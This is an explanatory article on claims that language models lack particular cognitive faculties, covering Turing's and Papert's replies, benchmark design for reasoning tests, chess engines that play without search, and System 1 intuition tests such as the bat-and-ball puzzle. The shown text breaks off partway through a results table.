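# Testing claims that language models lack a specific cognitive faculty

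## What it means to say that a language model lacks a faculty

A missing-faculty claim is the claim that a machine fails, or will fail, at some tasks because it lacks one mental capacity that people have. Critics have made such claims since before artificial intelligence had a name. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made one about intuition in chess. Later critics have made them about fast automatic judgement, the perception of wholes, planning, understanding other minds, learning unfamiliar games and, by 2026, the judgement needed for research. Most recent claims are about language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems.

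The usual argument runs like this:

1. People do task T by using faculty F.
2. The model fails at T.
3. So the model lacks F.
4. So the model, and others like it, will keep failing at tasks that call for F.

Step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2, because the model may have failed for a reason unrelated to F. Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because engineers may give the next model what this one lacks. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more careful version. A model with the capacity should succeed at every type of task for which the capacity suffices. If it fails at one, we should lower our confidence that it has the capacity, which no longer looks like the best explanation of its successes. How far depends on what else might explain the failure. A critic who concludes from one failure that the model lacks the faculty altogether has to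 assume that a faculty is all or nothing. That assumption would allow the same conclusion from any significant gap between people and models on a single task, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a misconception.

### Turing's reply

Alan Turing answered this kind of argument fifteen years before Dreyfus wrote. In the paper that proposed judging machines by their conversation, Turing (1950) grouped such objections under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities". The objector grants what machines have done so far but says "you will never be able to make one to do X". Turing's examples of X include having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new.

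Turing observed that people usually offered no support for these statements. He thought they were generalizing, mostly without noticing, from the thousands of machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Turing attributed many of the machines' limits to small memories. He thought the complaint that a machine cannot behave in many different ways was just a complaint about its storage. Until recently, machines with room for even a thousand digits had been very rare.

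Turing's diagnosis explains why people hold their belief but doesn't show that they are wrong, and he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view. The diagnosis weakens the case of a critic whose only evidence is past machines, but not that of a critic who can point to a feature of the design that rules F out. It also applies to optimists who have seen several supposed disabilities disappear and infer that the next will too, because they are also generalising from a small sample.

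### Three strengths of claim

In these claims, a faculty is a mental capacity that explains success on many different tasks and that can be present or absent while other capacities stay the same. There is good evidence that people can lose some capacities and keep others. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence from patients with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, usually after a stroke. Some of them can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. Language models may not have separable capacities like these. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, think that models presumably have no faculties in the sense of partly separate modules. If they are right, saying that a model lacks a faculty has no clear meaning, even when the model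 plainly fails a given task.

The definition of F can also determine in advance whether a model has it. Grzankowski and his co-authors note that people tend to feel discomfort when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If belief is defined to require that discomfort, a machine that doesn't feel it has no beliefs, whereas under a loose enough definition even a chess computer has many.

Missing-faculty claims come in three strengths, and they predict different things.

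The weakest claim is that certain models, on a certain date, will fail at tasks that need F. Next year's models might still succeed. Rapaport (2026) makes claims of this strength in *Has AI Succeeded?*, where he lists many things that language models lack. He offers the list as a set of research goals and warns that models improve so fast that some entries may already be out of date.

A stronger claim is that any model built and trained in the same way lacks the faculty. It predicts that bigger models will keep failing and that only a change of method will bring success, but it is hard to say which changes count as a change of method. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) names abduction, the inference from observations to their best explanation, as the missing capacity, and ties its absence to the way these models complete text token by token. On this account,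 GPT-5.1 is still a token completer despite its trained reasoning, and a later model that gained an "abduction engine" would only support the claim, because it would have needed the addition. The paper also grants that the statistics of text are often enough to mimic human causal reasoning. It is then hard to see what result could count against the claim, since failure fits it, success may be mimicry, and success with new parts counts as augmentation. A claim about a method becomes testable when its author says beforehand which changes would make it a different method.

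The strongest claim is that no computer, whatever its design, will ever have F. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Peter Denning, who lists things people do in language, such as building trust and cultivating wisdom, and argues that machines can't cover them all because there are only countably many programs but uncountably many mathematical functions. The mathematics is right, but it shows only that some functions can't be computed, and gives no reason to think that wisdom is one of them. Rapaport replies that the question remains empirical unless someone proves that these abilities can't be computed. But if F is defined as requiring biological tissue, then, as Millière and Rathkopf point out, silicon systems lack it by definition and no experiment is relevant.

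A failed test is direct evidence for only the weakest of these claims. A critic who makes either of the others also needs an argument about the method or about computation itself.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first and largest phase of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further, often with human ratings of its answers and automatic rewards for correct ones. When someone asks a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

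Each token gets one pass through the network, which allows only a limited amount of computation. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that transformers, the type of network behind most current models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. A chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, allows more computation because every extra token brings another pass. Later passes can also use the text produced so far, much as a student uses notes on paper. Developers now train "reasoning models" specifically to use this text well, and can set how much of it a model writes.

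Scaling means increasing a model's size, its training data and the computation spent on training. It does not include new training methods or added tools, so a model that got F from a new kind of training does not refute a critic who said that scaling would never supply F. GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44 (*Six misconceptions about large language models*, 2026). The software that connects a model to tools, feeds it inputs and carries out its actions is called a harness. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a system with a harness may have a capacity that the bare model lacks. A critic therefore has to say whether the bare model or the whole system lacks F.

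### Testing for a faculty: who is ahead in the queue?

Suppose a critic says that language models lack the faculty of ordering, the ability to fit facts about pairs of things into one sequence. A simple test describes a queue in which Amy is in front of Bob, Bob is in front of Cat, and Cat is in front of Dan, then asks whether Amy is in front of Dan. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark from queues like this, with 4 to 1,024 people in the main study. They shuffled the sentences and always asked about the two people at the ends.

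The model's "yes" is its performance, and the capacity behind that answer is its competence. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction to separate what speakers know of a language from what they manage to say. For machines, Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A model can have the competence and still perform badly, or perform well without it. A model that guesses will be right about half the time. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that these queues also allow a shortcut. Amy stands at one end, so she appears in only one sentence, and if that sentence puts her in front of Bob, she must be at the head. A model that uses this shortcut can answer correctly without working out the queue.

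A model can also fail a test because of auxiliary factors, which are causes other than lacking the faculty under test. One is too little room to compute. Averaged over the queues of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 answered correctly 77.1% of the time when it had to reply at once and 99.9% of the time at high reasoning effort. Someone who saw only the lower figure could have concluded that the model lacked the faculty. High effort did not remove every failure, however. With 2,048 people, the model was correct 94.0% of the time on the original wording and 65.0% on an equivalent rewording, though Jiang and Zhai caution that these queues were also presented differently from the shorter ones.

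Other auxiliary factors have nothing to do with effort. Language models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry", for example. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception, since the model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as individual letters. Another factor is interference inside the network. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. They found that a network could already contain a general procedure for the sums while memorised answers still worsened its results on new ones.

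A matched control task, which makes the same demands as the test except for F, helps to distinguish such causes of failure from a lack of the faculty. For the queue, one could keep the names, the long list and the yes-or-no format, and ask only whether the list contains the sentence "Cat is in front of Dan". If a model fails at this, it has trouble finding a sentence, and its failure on the harder question is little evidence about its ability to work out the order. Jiang and Zhai used controls to separate the effects of sentence order and phrasing in their rewordings. Reshuffling the sentences changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points, whereas fully rewriting them lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5, so nearly all of the drop came from the phrasing.

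Comparisons between models and people also need matched conditions. Millière and Rathkopf recount a study in which people did better than language models on deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, but the models had not. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

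Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in the training data. If the puzzle about Amy and Dan is on the web, a model may answer it correctly from memory. Using new queues with random names prevents the model from copying whole items, but the pattern may still be familiar, and nobody has settled how different an item must be to count as new. Jiang and Zhai replaced the relation itself with invented words. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1% with invented comparatives (made-up counterparts of words like "taller"). With invented direction words, it scored 54.6% on the reworded queues, barely above chance, even though the prompt spelled out the rule. Familiar words therefore cannot explain all of the model's success, but it did not reliably apply the rule to every new vocabulary.

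A perturbation test changes an item slightly to see whether the answer changes exactly when it should. If "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", the answer must stay the same, but if the question is changed to ask whether Dan is in front of Amy, the answer must flip. On items with 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 was right on 77.5% of the originals but got both the original and its rewording right in only 56.8% of pairs. When "left" and "right" replaced "in front" and "behind", it answered "yes" to 78% of the original questions, although half the correct answers were "no".

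Whether these results show that a model lacks the faculty of ordering depends partly on the standard for competence. Jiang and Zhai count a model as competent only if it answers correctly across the whole family of queues and under every equivalent wording, and even the strong models fail by that standard. Few people would meet it with a thousand names to keep track of. Under Millière and Rathkopf's definition, which allows for ideal conditions, GPT-5.4 looks competent over a wide range and unreliable beyond it. Further testing will not settle the part of the disagreement that is about which standard to use.

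### Errors in both directions

Millière and Rathkopf describe two biases that lead people to underrate models. The first, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that failing a test of some competence always shows that the competence is absent. The second, mechanistic chauvinism, arises when a model matches or beats people and the critic treats any difference between its strategy and ours as proof that the success is not genuine. For example, a model that looks up memorised sums is not competent at addition, because it cannot handle new ones, but on their view a model with a general procedure is competent, even if no human has ever added that way.

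The opposite error is to infer human faculties from fluent text. Mahowald and colleagues call this the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy, and it is older than language models. Rapaport recalls a conversation between a user pretending to be Hamlet and ELIZA, a 1960s program that matched patterns and gave canned replies. ELIZA repeated an earlier remark, and seeing it beside the latest exchange led the user to a new thought about the play, an insight that was entirely the user's own. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a way to guard against this error. If a system that plainly has no cognition can be built to reach the same score, nobody can infer cognition from the score alone. Such a demonstration is convincing for a fixed list of questions, but it is much harder to carry out for thousands of new items with controlled rewordings, because canned answers can't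 cover them all.

Auxiliary factors can legitimately explain a model's failure, but they can also be used to excuse a real lack of the faculty. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn that such explanations need independent evidence, which researchers rarely provide even for human subjects. A dispute over analogies illustrates the problem. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat average human performance on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then used a shuffled alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models had no general capacity for analogy. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models did badly unless they could run code. This reply is respectable because researchers can test it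 by giving the model help with counting. If the model still fails, trouble with counting does not explain the failure.

### "Justaism" and the critics' best answer

Turing noticed that explaining how a machine could do something machines supposedly couldn't did little to impress people. They thought the method, being mechanical, was "really rather base". People react similarly today when they say that a language model is *just* a next-token predictor. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) call this "Justaism", a term borrowed from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They argue that people who talk this way often fail to say which capacity is missing, or to show that it is.

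They answer the claim that a language model is "just a next-token predictor" with an analogy. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, so by the same reasoning we are "just next-child producers", yet a simple objective can produce a complicated system. They add that most current models are also trained on human feedback and rule-based rewards, so it is often false that they learn only to predict the next token. The claim that a model is "just a machine" is no stronger. If cognition is human by definition, then machines lack it, but biologists learned a good deal about animals by refusing to define emotion and self-awareness that way. Grzankowski and his co-authors make a related point. Correctly continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both predicting a token and doing a small exercise in logic. Both descriptions can be true, just as we can describe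 a person's neurons and also describe their reasons.

None of this shows that language models think, and Hussain and colleagues say that they make no positive case. They also exempt critics who specify what is missing, and those critics have the best answer to the charge. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller named meaning, the link between words and the world, as the missing capacity. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps a cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the messages and impersonates one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help against a bear, it cannot help because it has never met anything the words refer to. Bender and Koller thus specify what is missing, why the training cannot supply it, and where the failure should show. Their claim is also open to revision. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that models now take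 in images, and that a model which writes code, runs it and reads the error message gets some of the contact with the world that the octopus lacked, though most of it still arrives as text.

Claims that language models lack other named capacities have drawn similar replies. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue on grounds of rationality that language models do not think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply in *How LLMs Might Think* that this argument fails and leaves open the possibility that models think only by association. This disagreement is more definite than one about whether a model is "just" something.

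The description "next-token predictor" can be used to predict how a model will perform, not just to dismiss its abilities. Grzankowski and his co-authors complain that it explains every output after the fact and so predicts none, but Thomas McCoy and colleagues used it to predict that a system shaped by predicting text should do worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text, even on a task where probability is irrelevant. GPT-4 decoded a simple code correctly in 51% of cases when the solution was a likely sentence, and in 13% when it was an unlikely one. Reasoning models do much better at such tasks, but their accuracy still varies with the probability of the output. This is good evidence that the training objective affects performance. It does not establish that the ability to decode is absent, because a model without that ability could have got half of the likely sentences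 right only by guessing them from their probability alone, which a matched control could test.

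## Intuition in chess, from 1965 to networks that play without search

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, forecast that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He also forecast that in the same period a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) compared the chess forecast with existing programs. One played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board. Another, which Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote, two years before Simon's deadline.

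That sentence alone is the weakest kind of missing-faculty claim, because it describes only the machines of one year. Dreyfus went on to name what the programs lacked and to argue that digital computers could not have it.

### Zeroing in and counting out

The chess programs of the time chose a move by looking ahead through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 30⁶, or over 700 million, sequences of three moves by each side. A program therefore had to discard most branches unexamined, and programmers had to write rules of thumb, or heuristics, for choosing which. Simon believed that chess masters used such heuristics too, and that researchers could extract them by asking masters to think aloud.

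Dreyfus examined the start of one of these spoken records, taken from Simon's own work. The player says "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", meaning a rook, and only then tries out moves that might win it. Dreyfus called trying out moves "counting out" and the step before it "zeroing in". Psychologists might now assign zeroing in to System 1, their label for fast, automatic thinking. Dreyfus thought machines lacked three basic forms of human information processing and a fourth derived from them.

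Dreyfus thought that fringe consciousness lets the player notice the rook. Just as we are dimly aware of a ticking clock that we notice only when it stops, the player is dimly aware of cues from all over the board, which make one area look promising or dangerous. Dreyfus considered the reply that the player had been counting out moves unconsciously. If unconscious counting is good enough to find the rook, he asked, why does it stop there instead of continuing until the best move comes to mind? And if it is poor, what would the player gain by doing the same thing consciously?

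Essence/accident discrimination is the ability to see which features of a problem matter. Dreyfus found it in logic exercises, where Simon's group had done the insightful part themselves by sorting twelve rules into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones before writing the program that used them. In the chess example, the player has to see that the rook's lack of a defender matters and that most other facts about the position don't matter for the moment.

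Ambiguity tolerance is the ability to leave a concept partly undefined. Whether a chess piece is in danger depends on factors such as what attacks and defends it, who has the initiative, and whether a forced mate is coming. Some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus argued that a program must either use a crude definition and play crudely or pursue a full one and get stuck in a loop. A human player makes "danger" just precise enough for the decision at hand.

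Dreyfus derived perspicuous grouping from the other three. It means recognising something as typical of its kind because it resembles a clear example, without using a list of shared traits. Someone might recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne in this way, and a chess player who feels that the opponent "looks weak over here" might be doing the same with a position. Dreyfus thought progress in game playing would have to wait for a breakthrough in pattern recognition. Experiments on visual grouping now directly test a related ability in models that take images.

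He classed chess among activities that call for "global intuition" as well as counting out, and held that significant progress on these needed "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only prototype. He conceded that a machine could in principle calculate all of chess, since the game is finite, so the obstacle for chess was practical. He still thought that programs were probably near the limit of what they could do.

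### Papert's reply

Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, soon had a much stronger chess program. In 1967 the mathematician Seymour Papert arranged a game between Dreyfus and the program, and Dreyfus lost. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) recounts that a computing newsletter printed the moves with Dreyfus's phrase about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

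This is a fair defence of that one sentence. Papert replied by asking whether Greenblatt's program counted as a "significant" development. If it did not, because it was not a world champion, then the nearby limit was beyond the ability of most human players and was no embarrassment to anyone. If it did, Dreyfus's way of locating the limit had failed within two years, and he had given no reason to trust it elsewhere.

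Papert also offered other explanations for the early failures. The programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of bugs, they ran on tiny machines, and few people had worked on them. He asked whether a program played badly "because it is a computer or because it is an ignorant computer." These explanations are auxiliary factors in the sense of the last section, and Greenblatt had supplied independent evidence for them, since better debugging and programming tools had produced better chess.

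Papert replied to the point about "danger" that programmers often define things in terms of themselves. The factorial of n, for example, is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the definition is harmless because it stops at zero. The comparison is a little hasty, because the concept of danger doesn't guarantee a stopping point. But a programmer can impose one by ending the analysis after a set number of moves, which is also a way to make "danger" only as precise as necessary.

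Papert's most lasting point applies to all claims that a machine lacks some faculty. He contrasted a "faculty theory", in which intelligence comes from some special property of the brain, with an "epistemological theory", in which it comes from knowledge and operations on that knowledge. He held the second theory, so he expected an intelligent system to need a great deal of programming by many people. He put Dreyfus in the faculty camp, together with romantics who hoped that intelligence would emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines, an approach that has since done better than he expected.

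### What Deep Blue settled

In 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes Deep Blue as a culmination of early research on explicit search combined with heuristics. Deep Blue examined many millions of positions a second, whereas Dreyfus had cited an estimate that a person considers fewer than 100 before a move.

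The match refuted Dreyfus's forecast about performance. He had written that heuristic programs would always lose some games that people could win, and that attempts to evaluate chess positions without human forms of processing were "doomed to failure". Deep Blue's evaluations were good enough to win when combined with extensive search.

Deep Blue won by counting out, so its victory showed that a player can reach the top without zeroing in as people do. It did not show that a computer could have intuition. Wins and losses at chess had therefore been a poor test of the missing faculty. A better test would remove the counting out and measure how well the machine played without it.

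### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such a test. They took 10 million human games from Lichess, a free chess website, and extracted about 530 million positions. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine at the time, spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after that move. This gave 15.3 billion move values, which would have taken a single machine more than 24 years to compute.

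The researchers trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to reproduce these values. The network receives a position s and a legal move a, and assigns a probability to each of 128 equal bands of winning chances between 0% and 100%. Averaging over the bands, weighted by these probabilities, gives an expected value Q(s, a). The program computes Q for every legal move and plays the move with the highest Q, without ever generating the opponent's replies.

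Playing blitz, a fast form of chess, against people on Lichess, the largest network reached an Elo rating of 2895. Elo is a scale on which a lead of 200 points predicts that the stronger player will take about three quarters of the points. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where it had to find every move of the solution. Memory cannot explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, with these results:

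| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind network, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, move-choosing network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, position-judging network alone | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that learns by playing against itself. The programs differ in training and in how much of the game's history they receive, so small gaps in the table mean little, but search clearly still adds a lot.

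Ruoss and colleagues call the result against people "grandmaster level". Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", which is better supported. Online ratings run well above those from games over a board, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. The same DeepMind network was rated only 2299 against other programs on Lichess. It also relied on Stockfish to choose among its five best moves when it rated them all more than 99% certain to win, because on its own it sometimes failed to make progress and let the win slip.

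A defender of Dreyfus might object that scoring every legal move in turn is nothing like zeroing in, but Leela's move-choosing network gives probabilities for all the moves in a single pass, and it did about as well in the tournament. A more serious objection is that the DeepMind network learned from a search engine, Stockfish, so its apparent intuition is Stockfish's counting out in compressed form. The skill did come from there, but Dreyfus said that people learn games like chess "by rule and practice", and a master's practice includes a great deal of counting out. Learning from counting out should therefore not disqualify the network's intuition unless it also disqualifies the master's.

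### Does such a network look ahead?

A program without search may still contain a network that looks ahead internally. Finding out requires mechanistic evidence, which researchers get by changing the network's internal activity and watching its behaviour. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's move-choosing network on tactical puzzles. When they altered its activity on the squares where later moves of the solution would land, its choice of the immediate move changed far more than when they altered other squares. They followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compared several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers alternatives and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though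 this varies greatly between positions.

In April 2026, Lin, Jin and colleagues published the most detailed study of such a network's internals, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They split the activity of a Leela network into thousands of features, many of which respond to something a chess player could name, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. They then strengthened or weakened individual features and recorded how the move probabilities changed. The features that mattered for the network's two most probable moves overlapped by only 7% on average, so it seems to process several candidate moves in parallel.

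In one of their positions, which bears directly on Dreyfus, White can checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The move works because White's bishop also attacks h7 and Black's rook does not defend it. The network represents both facts. When Lin and colleagues made it treat h7 as defended by the rook, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%. Yet 28.8% is low for a mate in one, and the network gave a pawn capture a higher probability, 35.8%. When the researchers removed a white pawn on g2 that was irrelevant to the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Suppressing only the feature that represents that pawn had nearly the same effect.

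A pawn on the far side of the board changed how the network valued an attack on h7. This is close to what Dreyfus meant by cues on the fringe, at least in function. But here the influence was harmful, because the network treated an accidental feature as essential and an irrelevant pawn nearly hid a decisive move. This is only one position, and Lin and colleagues chose it partly because it exposes a blind spot. People also overlook mates in one.

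Further evidence indicates that good calculation inside the network does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead tests on puzzles that a network "forgot", and concludes that learned preferences override its look-ahead. Miłosz and colleagues report that the middle layers often find the winning move, but the final layer then ranks a safer move higher.

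Asking whether these networks perceive or calculate therefore assumes a sharper division than the evidence supports. They have a fixed number of layers, so they cannot work through millions of positions as Deep Blue did, but on some positions they do something like a short calculation before reaching a judgement. Dreyfus had asked why an unconscious calculation would not continue until it produced the best move, which is roughly what happens in these networks. This removes a reason for thinking that perception and calculation must be different in kind, though it doesn't show what happens in a chess master's head.

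### General language models at the board

None of the networks described so far is a language model. The DeepMind and Leela networks can only take chess positions and produce values or moves. General language models play much worse. Of the models tested in *LLM CHESS* (2025), only OpenAI's o3 did better than the average player on chess.com, whose rating is about 611. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that by April 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led the general models on the AI Chess Leaderboard with a rating of 1869. That would be the rating of a good club player if the leaderboard's scale matched human ratings, which it may not. The list predates the strongest models of late 2026.

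*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports that a Llama language model reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess. This suggests that general language models, like Papert's ignorant computer, mainly lack training in chess rather than intuition for it.

Impressive play can also lead people to overestimate a language model. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a small language model that plays at a rating of 2697 and explains its moves in words. Queen contains a board-reading network from Leela. Without that network, Queen's rating dropped to 514 and it lost all 32 of its games, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026). The combined system's strong chess judgement comes almost entirely from the Leela network.

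### Was Dreyfus refuted or vindicated?

Dreyfus held that digital computers could not do what a chess player does before counting out. The case that this claim has been refuted is that digital computers now choose strong moves without explicit search, even in positions absent from their training data.

One can argue that Dreyfus was vindicated, because his real target was the programs of his day, in which people wrote explicit rules and the machine applied them one at a time. Nobody ever wrote rules that picked master-level moves without search. Programs managed it by learning from a vast number of examples, and Dreyfus had said that people learn their least formal skills by example too. He also quoted with approval a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that fairly describes a neural network. It was that machines might need to work in terms of "patterns, concepts,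 and vague similarities", with no simple job for any single component.

This defence is weakened by the fact that Dreyfus did not limit his claim to handwritten rules. He knew of a program that generated and evaluated its own features for recognising letters, and he judged that it too lacked the flexibility of human recognition. He granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain-like device, but dismissed the idea because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them would take far too long. Chess networks avoided that obstacle because they don't simulate a brain. Dreyfus had expected Shannon's machine to be a different kind of hardware, but it turned out to be a program for an ordinary computer.

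His claim about digital computers was therefore wrong, although he was right about what the early programs were missing. He introduced fringe consciousness as a form of information processing that explains how people find good moves. He could still insist that it has to be conscious, but a strong move isn't evidence for or against experience. The pawn on g2 would now give him a better objection. If irrelevant pieces distract these networks much more often than they distract human masters playing at the same speed, the networks still lack part of what he described. A perturbation test could measure this by adding and removing such pieces and giving the same positions to the networks and the masters.

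## Fast, intuitive answers in language models

Psychologists who divide thinking into two kinds call the fast, automatic kind System 1 and the slow, deliberate kind System 2. Critics have used this division to make two claims about language models that cannot both be literally true: that the models lack System 1, and that they have only System 1.

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, describe language models as reliant on structured, step-by-step processing. They call this a critical limitation because people move between quick heuristics and careful analysis to suit the situation. By contrast, the cognitive scientist Ron Sun (2024) argues in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* that language models correspond well to human intuition and instinct but lack explicit, rule-governed thought. Michal Kosinski, who co-wrote the main experiment on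 this question, made a similar point more bluntly in an interview with Reese (2023), in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, saying that all these models can do is "intuit the next word in a sentence".

Daniel Kahneman, whose book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made the two systems famous, made remarks that support both claims. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top Go player, he said that AI "seems to be mimicking intuitive skills in System 1", Fortune (2017) reported. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Daniel Kahneman* (January 2020), he called deep learning "more like a system one product" and said that it had no System 2, no grasp of causality and no way to represent meaning, whereas human System 1 has a model of the world. At an online debate that December, he said that human System 1 contains much more than its counterpart in AI, according to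 a viewer's account, gigasquid's *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* (2020).

Kahneman thought that deep learning had reproduced only part of System 1 and had no System 2 at all, so he was not contradicting himself. The two claims conflict only if both sides use "System 1" in the same sense, which they mostly don't.

### What System 1 includes

Kahneman's standard example of System 1 was two plus two, where the answer comes to mind. With 27 times 14, only the method comes to mind, and carrying it out takes effort, occupies short-term memory and prevents you from doing other things. But he also said that it is easier to think of System 1 as "a family of activities". The passage of his book quoted in Fortune lists expert intuition, heuristic intuition, perception and memory among them, and even knowing that there is a lamp on your desk.

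Ziabari and colleagues mean a quick shortcut that saves people the effort of a full analysis. Kosinski means an automatic response, because the network cannot slow down internally and examine its assumptions before it produces the next word. Kahneman's remark about AlphaGo concerned expert recognition, which he also saw in chess, where all the moves that occur to a very good player are strong. The networks that play well without search arguably have this ability.

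The role of bodily feeling is less clear. Trappenberg, in *Foundation models are not the brain*, says that System 1 often decides by "gut feeling" but still thinks that language models resemble it. Sun counts instinct among the things that language models capture, although Sun's own examples of human instinct include sucking for milk and jumping away from snakes. Sun's argument rests partly on removing "innate" and "in animals" from one dictionary's definition of instinct to make it agree with another's. The unedited definition would exclude all language models. Kahneman objected to calling System 1 "instinctive" because it includes learned skills such as driving. He wasn't sure that a machine would need a body, but he thought it would need perception, so that its words had some connection to the things they described.

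People and other animals also have a model of the world, which lets them anticipate what will happen next. In a 2020 paper, Francesca Rossi's team at IBM made much the same complaint as Kahneman. According to the summary in *Third Wave of AI*, they thought machine learning resembles System 1 because it builds models from data and gives imprecise, biased results, but lacks the basic notions of causality and common sense that human System 1 has.

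### The bat and the ball

The best-known test of the two systems is a puzzle. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost?

The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so

x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, which gives 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05.

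The ball costs 5 cents. In general, if the two prices add up to T and differ by D, the tempting answer is T − D, which is twice the correct answer, (T − D)/2.

The psychologist Shane Frederick used this puzzle and two others in the Cognitive Reflection Test, published in 2005. In one, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The answer is five minutes, but "100" is tempting. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day. If it covers a lake in 10 days, it covers half the lake in 9, though many people say 5.

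The wrong answers to these puzzles are informative. Someone who says "10 cents" has understood enough of the question to pick out two numbers, then done the easiest thing with them. A machine with no fast shortcuts should either solve the puzzle or make errors with no particular pattern. So in a test for something like System 1, tempting errors are better evidence than correct answers.

### Errors that rose and then fell

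Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, gave such puzzles to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to the version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. They used 150 new puzzles, 50 of each of Frederick's three types. They also recruited 500 people, gave each a few of the tasks, and dropped the 45 who admitted using a language model or other outside help. These are the results for the people and five of the models:

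| Respondent | Correct | Tempting error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3-babbage | 15% | Under 5% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% |
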